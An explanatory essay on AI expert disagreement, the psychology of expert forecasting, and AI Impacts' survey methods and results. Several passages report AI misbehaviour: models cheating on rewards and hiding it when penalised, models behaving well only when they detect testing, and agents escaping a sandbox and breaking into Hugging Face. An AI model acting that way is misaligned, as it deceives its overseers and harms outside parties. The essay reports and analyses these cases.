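# Do AI experts understand where AI is heading? Surveys, forecasting records and the measurement of expert disagreement

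## The dispute and what it is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or writing software. AI researchers, the people who publish or do technical work in the field, disagree about where AI is heading. Some expect machines to surpass people at almost everything within a few years, and think humanity might not survive it. Others call that science fiction. Researchers also disagree about how much good AI will do.

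The dispute began in online forums in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked the world's leading AI scientists when machines would reach various milestones, whether AI would be good or bad for the world, and whether it would kill everyone. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay by Scott Alexander, reports that 352 answered. In September 2026 a resignation at one of the leading AI companies put the dispute on the evening news.

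Two questions underlie the dispute: whether people who know how to build AI also know where it is heading, and how to measure what experts expect from it, good and bad. The answers matter to governments because they now take advice from the people who build AI. In November 2026 the European Union held its first leaders' summit on AI. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that one of the two outside guests on the program was Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning.

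Authority alone will not settle the first question, because leading experts who share a knowledge of how to build AI disagree about its dangers. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's systems. Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three without deep concerns about the risks.

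### What the worried researchers say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected replies from others in the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that nobody at the company yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called the worry common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity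 would be lucky to get through.

Coxon and Hubinger both said that current models pose no extinction risk, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. They fear a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

These replies are good evidence of what their writers believe, but much weaker evidence of how many colleagues agree, since the people who replied were those who wanted to speak. Coxon's own thread contains some evidence against wide agreement. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes."

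Paul Christiano has given the fullest argument. He helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, in which people's ratings steer the model, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that once AI systems do AI research, they will help build better systems, which will do it faster, and that progress will speed up sharply within a year or two. He also argues that current training rewards models for high scores, and that the models increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Together, these trends could produce billions of very capable agents whose aims nobody has managed to check.

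In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio explains the training problem by comparing AI models to highway drivers who are rewarded for arriving early. When the police put up speed detectors, the drivers learn where they are and slow down only there. Bengio says AI models already do something similar, behaving well when they can tell that someone is testing them.

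Christiano's main evidence is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He thinks the break-in unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over.

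LeCun blames the same break-in on bad engineering. The agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed." He considers such incidents entirely preventable. Both readings fit the facts of July, but they lead to different forecasts about more capable agents. LeCun expects good design to contain them, while Christiano says none of the available fixes can yet be relied on. Knowing how the July agents worked is not enough to decide between those forecasts.

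### Three kinds of dismissal

People who wave away the risk of extinction do so on quite different grounds, and only some of those grounds are technical.

One position is that AI cannot take over the world. LeCun called the idea science fiction in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to a Korean-language report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He argued that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. If he is right that progress is gradual, that rules out a sudden takeover, but not obviously an eventual one.

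The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more philosophical version of the argument, which Alexander quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker denies that intelligence is a quantity that increases from animals through people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. His reply seems right, but it leaves open how much a very intelligent machine could do while it still depends on people to build and run things in the physical world. Optimists interviewed for newspapers tend to base their case on this dependence.

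Another reason for skepticism is timing. Vox's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018) described skeptics who thought advanced AI was so far off that there was no point in thinking about it yet. This position depends on when advanced AI is expected and makes no claim about what superhuman machines would do, so it weakens whenever the expected dates move closer.

The AI researcher and author Gary Marcus holds a similar view. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but denies that they are superintelligent now, or that they are trying to take over now or will be anytime soon. He also argues that even if machines were superintelligent and hostile, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human. He says he has never seen anyone in the worried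 camp do this with sophistication, or show that they understand how wars work.

The remaining ground, also from Marcus, is that the risk takes attention from harms already under way. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that he accepts AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse. But he thinks a decade of talk about extinction has mostly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the extinction story one that the AI industry itself has imposed. In September, Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered the charge that such talk is marketing by saying that he would burn his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving. Neither the charge nor his answer is much evidence about whether the danger is real.

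This last position is a judgment about priorities, so someone can hold it and still think extinction fairly likely. The priorities may also compete less than they appear to. Rosie Campbell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, told Vox that present failures are small examples of the later problem. Researchers in her field had already seen systems that predict reoffending learn the courts' bias from court records.

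A survey that reports only the share of "unconcerned" experts mixes together three groups with different views. Researchers who think an AI takeover is impossible will put its probability near zero for any period. Those who think it is distant may say zero for this decade and 20% for the century. Those who care more about present harms could give almost any number.

### Four things called the trajectory

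"Where AI is heading" has at least four meanings. It can refer to capabilities, meaning what AI systems will be able to do in a given year, or to the dates when they will be able to do particular things. It can also refer to how the use of these systems will affect society, including work, elections, medicine and war, or to catastrophic risk, the chance of an irreparable outcome such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over the machines.

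Skill at building neural networks should help most with predicting what AI will be able to do. Predicting when also depends on how much money and computing power companies commit, and on whether AI speeds up its own development. The effects on society are at least as much a subject for economists as for AI researchers. Catastrophic risk depends on all of these and on how governments and armies would respond. Marcus can therefore accept that Coxon knows what his colleagues think and still deny that such people have broad expertise about how the world works. If technical skill gives Hubinger no special insight into extinction, the same is true of LeCun.

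Bengio's career shows that one person can be right about some of the four and wrong about others. He told CBS News that the scientific goal of his early work has succeeded "beyond our expectations." But he got the dates wrong. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying in a talk, "We thought AI would happen in decades or centuries." He also says that he should have seen the most serious dangers earlier, and that he was focused on the good side of his work. He now thinks society would be unready for superhuman machines even if alignment were solved, because people could use obedient machines against each other.

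Hinton had been telling audiences that machines might get smarter than people within ten years. Then he heard Christiano say that it might happen in the next 18 months, called that terrifying, and said he would pass it on to the European leaders. So Hinton and Christiano are not independent sources for the 18-month figure. Christiano also gave a wide range in September, when he said, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*, that full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away.

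Most AI researchers have thought less about dates than either man. Alexander points out that many of the scientists Grace surveyed had invented a new computer vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars, and may never have thought about human-level AI in the terms she used.

### Who counts as an expert

Grace treated anyone who had published at the leading conferences NeurIPS or ICML as an expert. This includes academic researchers, who may know one technique deeply but lack an overview of the field, and company researchers who publish. Company researchers can see systems before the public does. They also tend to own shares in their employers, and Anthropic's stock market listing has made many of its staff rich.

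Safety researchers such as Hubinger and Christiano study how AI systems fail, so they have probably thought longest about catastrophe. But worry about AI can lead people into that work, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement in a randomly chosen group. Economists study how new technology affects jobs and growth, and may know little about neural networks. Forecasters need no background in AI. They are worth consulting because they have a record of stating probabilities and comparing them with events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock called the best of them superforecasters.

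Many people fit several of these descriptions. LeCun has the academic prizes, served as chief AI scientist at Meta, and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He says AI needs an entirely new kind of system, so he too has a stake in his view of today's models.

### Reading a stated probability

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, from 0 to 100%, usually by some date. No single outcome can refute a forecast of 10%. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts, to check whether about one in ten of the events she puts at 10% occur. No such series exists for human extinction. Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and, in the same answer, that "nobody knows how to estimate it," as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia has complained that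 all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. That cannot yet be true of the extinction estimate, because the decade it covers has hardly begun.

Experts' forecasts can look comparable even when they are about different outcomes. Hubinger's figure is for the death of every human by about 2036. Christiano's best-known figure, roughly 50%, is for an AI takeover, which some people might survive, and it assumes that developers build as fast and as easily as they can. Coxon gave a date but no probability. Deadlines can also be misreported. The Los Angeles Times gives Hubinger's period correctly in its article, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which ends several years earlier.

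Many people's estimates can be combined in more than one way. Suppose seven researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60%. The mean, the sum divided by seven, is 14%, which is higher than five of the seven answers. The median, the middle answer when they are listed in order, is 5%. The lower quartile, the middle of the three answers below the median, is 1%, and the upper quartile, the middle of the three above it, is 20%. Roughly half the group lies between the two quartiles. If the highest answer changes from 60 to 95%, the mean rises to 19%, while the median and both quartiles stay the same.

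The median describes a typical respondent better than the mean does, but it doesn't reflect how alarmed the worried minority is, which a government weighing a risk to everyone might want to know. The two can differ widely in real data. When Alexander compared Grace's 2016 and 2022 surveys, the experts' expected dates for 32 milestones had moved back by a mean of about one year and a median of three. The mean was smaller because the dates for three milestones had jumped forward by 14 to 29 years.

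## When expertise brings the ability to predict

Chess masters see moves in seconds that weaker players never consider, but people in some other occupations still predict worse than a simple formula after decades of work. Psychologists who compared such groups concluded that much of the difference comes from the task.

### Why some professions learn to judge well

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why researchers disagreed about how good experts are. Researchers who found experts' decisions flawed had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had mostly studied fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. Shanteau argued that competence requires a suitable task as well as knowledge, certain psychological traits, thinking skills and good decision strategies.

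The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) summarise James Shanteau's 1992 review of occupations in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did only some parts of their work well. An auditor, for example, may be very good at judging how much customers owe a firm but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions.

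Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition fails, and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition works. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can pick up reliably indicate what will happen next. The expert must also have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

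Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, because infected babies show early signs and the nurses have seen many babies. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. A stock trader may have just as much practice, but any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved it, so there is little to learn. People can still learn when outcomes are regular but uncertain. Poker players, for example, improve even though they lose many good bets.

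Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. He must have been confident, but his confidence was not evidence that his intuitions were sound. Kahneman and Klein found no feeling that distinguishes correct intuitions from mistaken ones, for experts or anyone else.

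Kahneman and Klein set these conditions for intuition, the judgement that comes to mind without deliberate working, and not for explicit methods such as plotting a trend and extending it. They accept that formulas can pick up weak regularities that people miss, and they cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat professionals in 63, matched them in 65 and did worse in 8. Their argument therefore counts most against AI forecasts based on an expert's intuition, and less against those with a stated method.

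### What feedback AI forecasters get

People who train neural networks get excellent feedback on that work, because they can change the method, run it again, and soon see whether the model improved. Kahneman worried about experts who take knowledge that serves them well for one purpose and use it for another. His example was the financial analyst who can judge whether a firm will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. How far this concern applies to AI researchers depends on what they are predicting.

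Next year's benchmark scores are the most favourable case for expert prediction. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which developers compare AI models. Such forecasts have most of the features Shanteau lists as helpful: the task repeats, the results are objective, and a forecaster can split the question up by test and by company. But the material changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data. Still, Kahneman and Klein's regularity condition seems to hold fairly well from one year to the next. Their feedback condition holds for people who write their forecasts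 down, but researchers who don't can easily misremember what they expected.

Predicting the date of human-level AI has few of the features that Shanteau associates with good expert performance. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found only one that clearly helps the forecaster, that people expect some errors. Human-level AI has never existed, researchers disagree about what would count as it, and most people who name a date will not learn for decades how accurate they were.

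Kahneman and Klein's regularity condition is harder to apply to the date of human-level AI. They consider long-term political forecasting impossible because too much depends on chance. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody can specify. Some parts of AI development are steadier. Sarma and colleagues point out that growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and that models have improved regularly with scale. But a forecaster must still estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs, and no one has observed that threshold.

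Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress by insight. Managers can often estimate how long a large project will take, whereas mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. People who forecast human-level AI by extending computing trends assume that it requires only grind, often without arguing that no new idea is necessary. LeCun thinks AI needs an entirely new kind of system, which would require insight. If he is right, the trend forecasts are unjustified, but so is any confident claim that human-level AI is far away, since nobody can predict when the new idea will come.

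Forecasts of human extinction meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. There are no earlier cases from which to learn the warning signs, and if extinction followed a forecast that was too low, nobody would be left to learn from the error. Another year of survival is also weak evidence about the risk, because its probability is 99% if the yearly risk is 1% and 99.9% if the yearly risk is 0.1%. The question has three features that Shanteau associates with poor expert judgement: it concerns behaviour, the event can happen at most once, and little except subjective analysis is possible.

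Forecasters can do somewhat better by asking separately whether AI agents will evade their controls, whether developers will notice, and whether the agents could then kill everyone. The Hugging Face break-in in July gave feedback on the first question, some on the second and none on the third. Even where feedback exists, it may be misleading. If, as Bengio says, models behave well because they notice they are being tested, each good result makes developers more confident without making the models safer.

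Armstrong and Sotala also compared 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They reported that experts' and non-experts' predictions looked alike, and took this to show that AI experts have no advantage over others. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their better evidence against the experts' predictions is that the dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, guesses that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds, though possibly still quite informative.

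### What happened when Tetlock kept score

The best-known test of experts' predictions comes from politics. For almost 20 years Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). There were 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed, and Tetlock then waited to see which one happened.

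*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, a 2011 Cato Unbound essay by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the average expert's forecasts were only slightly better than random guessing. Simple rules that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did best.

Experts' accuracy depended on how they thought, while their qualifications and access to classified information made no difference. Tetlock called the less accurate group hedgehogs. They explained everything with one big idea and often called things certain or impossible. The more accurate group, the foxes, drew on many ideas and changed direction within an argument. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary on the Overcoming Bias blog, reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. It also reports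 that foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside it. Hedgehogs seem to have used their extra knowledge in their own field to defend their big idea.

The experts in the study predicted better than other people did. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, thinks the common summary that experts can't predict leaves this out. Tetlock and Gardner say that knowledge helps up to about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that a doctorate or a Nobel Prize adds almost nothing after that.

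The same limit may not hold in AI, where a newspaper reader knows much less of what matters. But Tetlock's method can still be used there. It requires questions whose answers will become known and a simple rule to compare the experts against. For next year's benchmark scores, the rule would be to extend the recent trend. A researcher whose forecasts are no more accurate than that has not shown forecasting skill, however good her models are.

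It isn't clear what "more of the same" would predict about the date of human-level AI. One forecaster could say that machines won't reach it next year because they never have. Another could point out that their abilities have risen every year, and predict that they will reach it when that trend gets to the human level. Only forecasts of early dates can be tested soon. Events will show fairly quickly whether a forecast of 2028 was right, but someone who says 2060 could be wrong for a whole career before events show it. For extinction, a rule that always predicts "not this year" has been right every year so far, and would be right every year until extinction happened.

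*An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) reports a different objection to Tetlock's test, from the economist John Cochrane. He argued that the hedgehog's strength is understanding what causes what, which helps with conditional forecasts of the form "if this happens, that will follow", and that Tetlock's questions did not capture these. Tetlock and Gardner took the objection seriously. It matters for AI because Christiano's main argument, that progress will speed up sharply if AI systems do AI research, has this form. He could be right about that and wrong about when AI systems will do AI research. But a conditional forecast can't be scored until its condition holds, so an expert who relies on one is asking people to trust it before it can be tested.

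### Technical knowledge against forecasting skill

Should a government that wants to know where AI is heading ask people who understand AI, or people with a record of accurate forecasts?

AI researchers may have an advantage over general forecasters in predicting AI. A good general forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. For example, she can estimate whether a president will lose office this year by looking up how often presidents do. There are few similar cases for advanced AI, and the subject involves a great deal of technical detail. A person has to know how models are trained to tell whether a high test score reflects real ability or leaked test questions. Researchers at the leading companies also see systems months before anyone else.

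The case for forecasters is that they did better than intelligence analysts, whom similar arguments had once favoured. From 2011 to 2015 a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament of forecasts about world politics, and Tetlock's team of volunteers won it. Forecasts can be compared by Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Giving 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and lower scores are better. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that on more than 400 questions the volunteers' average scores were 25 to 70% lower than those of several rivals, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. The analysts had more inside information, but having information is different from weighing it well.

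Weighing evidence well reduces false alarms. In an illustration with rough figures, Tetlock and colleagues show superforecasters and ordinary forecasters both predicting half of the events that happen, but superforecasters raise false alarms on 16% of the events that don't happen, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters.

These victories came on a narrow range of questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says that the questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. The organisers picked events that they thought had a 10 to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that, as of 2022, nobody had tested how well superforecasters adapt to very rare ones. Later tournaments have put AI questions to both groups and measured their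 accuracy.

Without similar past cases, neither forecasters nor AI researchers have a base rate to start from, so the lack of such cases doesn't by itself favour the researchers. For next year's benchmarks, past scores provide a base rate and technical knowledge helps to correct it, so a researcher who has learned to forecast should do best. For the date of human-level AI, researchers know more about the obstacles and forecasters are more used to being wrong, and I don't think either advantage is obviously larger. Neither group has shown any skill at predicting extinction.

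### How an outsider can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree when she cannot follow the technical argument well enough to decide it. He lists five kinds of evidence she can use: the experts' arguments, including their replies to each other; how many other experts agree with each; how qualified people rate each expert, including by awarding degrees and prizes; the experts' interests and biases; and their past records. The table applies these to the three AI forecasts.

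| Evidence | Next year's benchmark scores | Date of human-level AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Outsiders can follow a trend and check the data | They turn on technical points, such as whether AI needs a new idea | They turn on how machines and governments would act in a situation nobody has seen |
| Agreement | Matters little, because the answer soon arrives | Experts disagree by decades and borrow dates from one another | Winners of the same Turing Award disagree |
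| Credentials | Relevant, since they reward work on models like those under test | They show skill at building AI, which is only part of the question | No degree or prize certifies this skill |
| Interests | Companies gain from high scores | Early dates attract investors, and late ones suit rivals with other methods | Money and reputations depend on both answers |
| Past record | Anyone can compile one within a few years | Some early dates have failed, and most others are not yet due | None |

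Goldman warns against simply counting how many experts agree. If a guru's followers accept whatever he says, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Additional experts count only to the extent that they would have noticed if the others were wrong, so Hinton's 18-month figure doesn't count as additional evidence, because he borrowed it. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if two people with the same training reach opposite answers, the answers probably don't come from the training.

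Experts' interests are less useful than usual for judging bias in these forecasts, because they could push predictions in any direction. Selection may be a bigger source of bias. AI Impacts thinks that optimists about AI progress are more likely to enter the field and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published, so the published dates are too early.

Goldman thought that experts' track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because a specialist's claim often becomes checkable by anyone. For example, people who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. AI researchers can build such records on short-run questions. But it is an open question whether a good record of predicting benchmark results is evidence of skill at predicting human extinction, and a layperson has no way to settle it.

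### Whether AI forecasting has become a field

AI experts' credentials would help more if they were in the subject being forecast. In *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI researchers study how to build systems and that no established field studied when transformative AI would arrive. He therefore said that his own view neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had one behind it.

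Some of this is now out of date. Sarma and colleagues describe research groups that measure what AI systems can do, forecasting platforms, regular surveys, and models that forecast AI progress from computing power. People now work full time on these questions, and they can check one another's short-run forecasts.

The more important half of Karnofsky's claim still holds. Sarma and colleagues call the methods immature because too few long-run forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities are reliable, and because few outsiders have checked the most influential models. They also report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates and risk. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that some researchers define experts by their reputation among peers, while others require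 repeatably better performance. AI forecasting has experts by the first definition, but so far it can have experts by the second only on short-run questions.

### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a probability needs some justification before a government acts on it, and that this can come from past cases, a theory or the forecaster's own judgement. A car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class (a set of past cases close enough to the new one to learn from). The probability of an asteroid strike can be estimated from physical theory and counts of asteroids and craters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has neither kind of support, because no past event is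 similar enough and no theory leads from known facts to a number. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

A forecaster's good record on other questions does not make her estimate for a rare event reliable, because the usual scoring method barely penalizes errors about small probabilities. If an event has true probability *p* and she says *f*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The second term is her penalty for being wrong about the probability. If the truth is 50% and she says 60%, the penalty is 0.1², or 0.01. If the truth is 0.1% and she says 1%, ten times too high, the penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081, less than a hundredth as large. She could exaggerate every small risk tenfold and still look like an excellent forecaster. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring instead, because it heavily penalizes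 giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. But this still requires waiting for enough rare events to occur, which is not an option for extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor still favour government action on the risk, through policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They also think a democratic government owes its citizens better reasons for burdensome restrictions than a risk estimate that reasonable people can reject.

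Tetlock and colleagues had made the best reply two years earlier, when they were answering Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events. Taleb had attacked forecasting tournaments and called for strong precautions against catastrophic risks. They argued that he must be using probabilities without admitting it, because even he dismisses some risks as frivolous, and he can only do so by judging them too unlikely. If likelihood didn't matter, anyone with a frightening story could stop a technology, whether genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. A government that refuses to state a probability therefore still acts on one that nobody can examine.

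This also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, up to a point. Imagine a safety rule that would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe and that costs a thousandth of what the catastrophe would destroy. The rule is worth adopting if the chance is above 0.2%. A government that requires every policy to be worthwhile even at negligible risk will reject it, and so acts as if it knew the chance was below 0.2%, which it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the worried experts don't know the chance is above 0.2% either, and that having to act on some number doesn't make anyone's number accurate. I think this argument succeeds against treating the risk as zero by default, but doesn't answer their complaint about the figures themselves. The difference between one expert's 5% and another's 10% should carry very little weight. Judging whether the chance is above some low threshold requires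 much less precision, and a government can work out the threshold for each policy.

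## What AI researchers say about when machines will match people

Some AI researchers expect human-level AI very soon and others expect it in a century, so finding the typical view requires asking everyone in a defined group the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. In one of them, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

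Katja Grace's 2016 survey became the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts ran it again in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, so the results can show how opinion has changed. The paper on the first round was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

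In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, trying to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Its 2016 and 2022 surveys had covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of those invited, or 2,778 people, took part. They spent about 15 minutes on the questions, and AI Impacts paid them, typically $50.

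AI Impacts divided respondents at random so that no one saw every question, and two of these divisions affect the dates. In one, some people got a question about tasks and others got a question about occupations. The tasks question, which 1,714 people answered, was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, to consider what would be feasible whether or not anyone chose to do it, and to assume that science would continue without a major disruption.

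The occupations question received 774 answers and was about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Before answering it, respondents gave dates for the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

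Separately, half of all respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

Each respondent got a wording at random, so the groups should hold similar opinions on average. A large difference between their answers has to come from the wording.

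### From three answers to one date

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed data from 2023 in which researchers were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. A researcher who gave those answers in 2023 thought HLMI was 10% likely by 2028, 50% likely by 2043 and 90% likely by 2073.

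She gave no probabilities for the years in between, so Grace and colleagues estimate them by fitting a gamma distribution, a hump that starts at the present and has a long tail into the future. The height of the hump *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/θ), where *k* sets its shape and θ stretches it. The area under the hump up to a given year is the probability that HLMI has arrived by then. They choose the *k* and θ that minimize the squared differences between these probabilities and her three answers. For this researcher, *k* is about 1.6 and θ is about 15.5 years. The fitted probabilities are within roughly a percentage point of each of her answers, and the fit also gives 24% for 2033 and 82% for 2063, years she didn't mention.

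Grace and colleagues do this for every respondent, then average the probabilities for each future year. Newspapers report the year in which that average reaches 50%, though it may not match any respondent's own forecast. If half the group thinks HLMI is 95% likely by 2047 and the other half thinks it is 5% likely, the average is 50% and the reported date is 2047.

Averaging the years instead would not have made sense, because a few people named years so distant that the mean wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

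### How the dates have moved

The table gives the 50% dates from all four rounds. Grace and colleagues published the dates for the first three, and Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, reported those for the fourth. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
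|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio gives an HLMI date of 2059 for the 2022 survey round. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave the same date, about 37 years away. Grace and colleagues later published 2060, but the one-year difference doesn't affect any substantive conclusion.

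The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The wider sample doesn't explain the jump, since respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. By December 2024 the date had come forward by another five years.

Revisions like these cast doubt on the earlier answers, because a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. Two revisions in the same direction don't prove that researchers were slow to update, since the news may have surprised everyone both times. Still, 2042 is hard to treat as the profession's settled judgement when similar respondents gave 2060 to the same question about two and a half years earlier. It is also nearly two years old.

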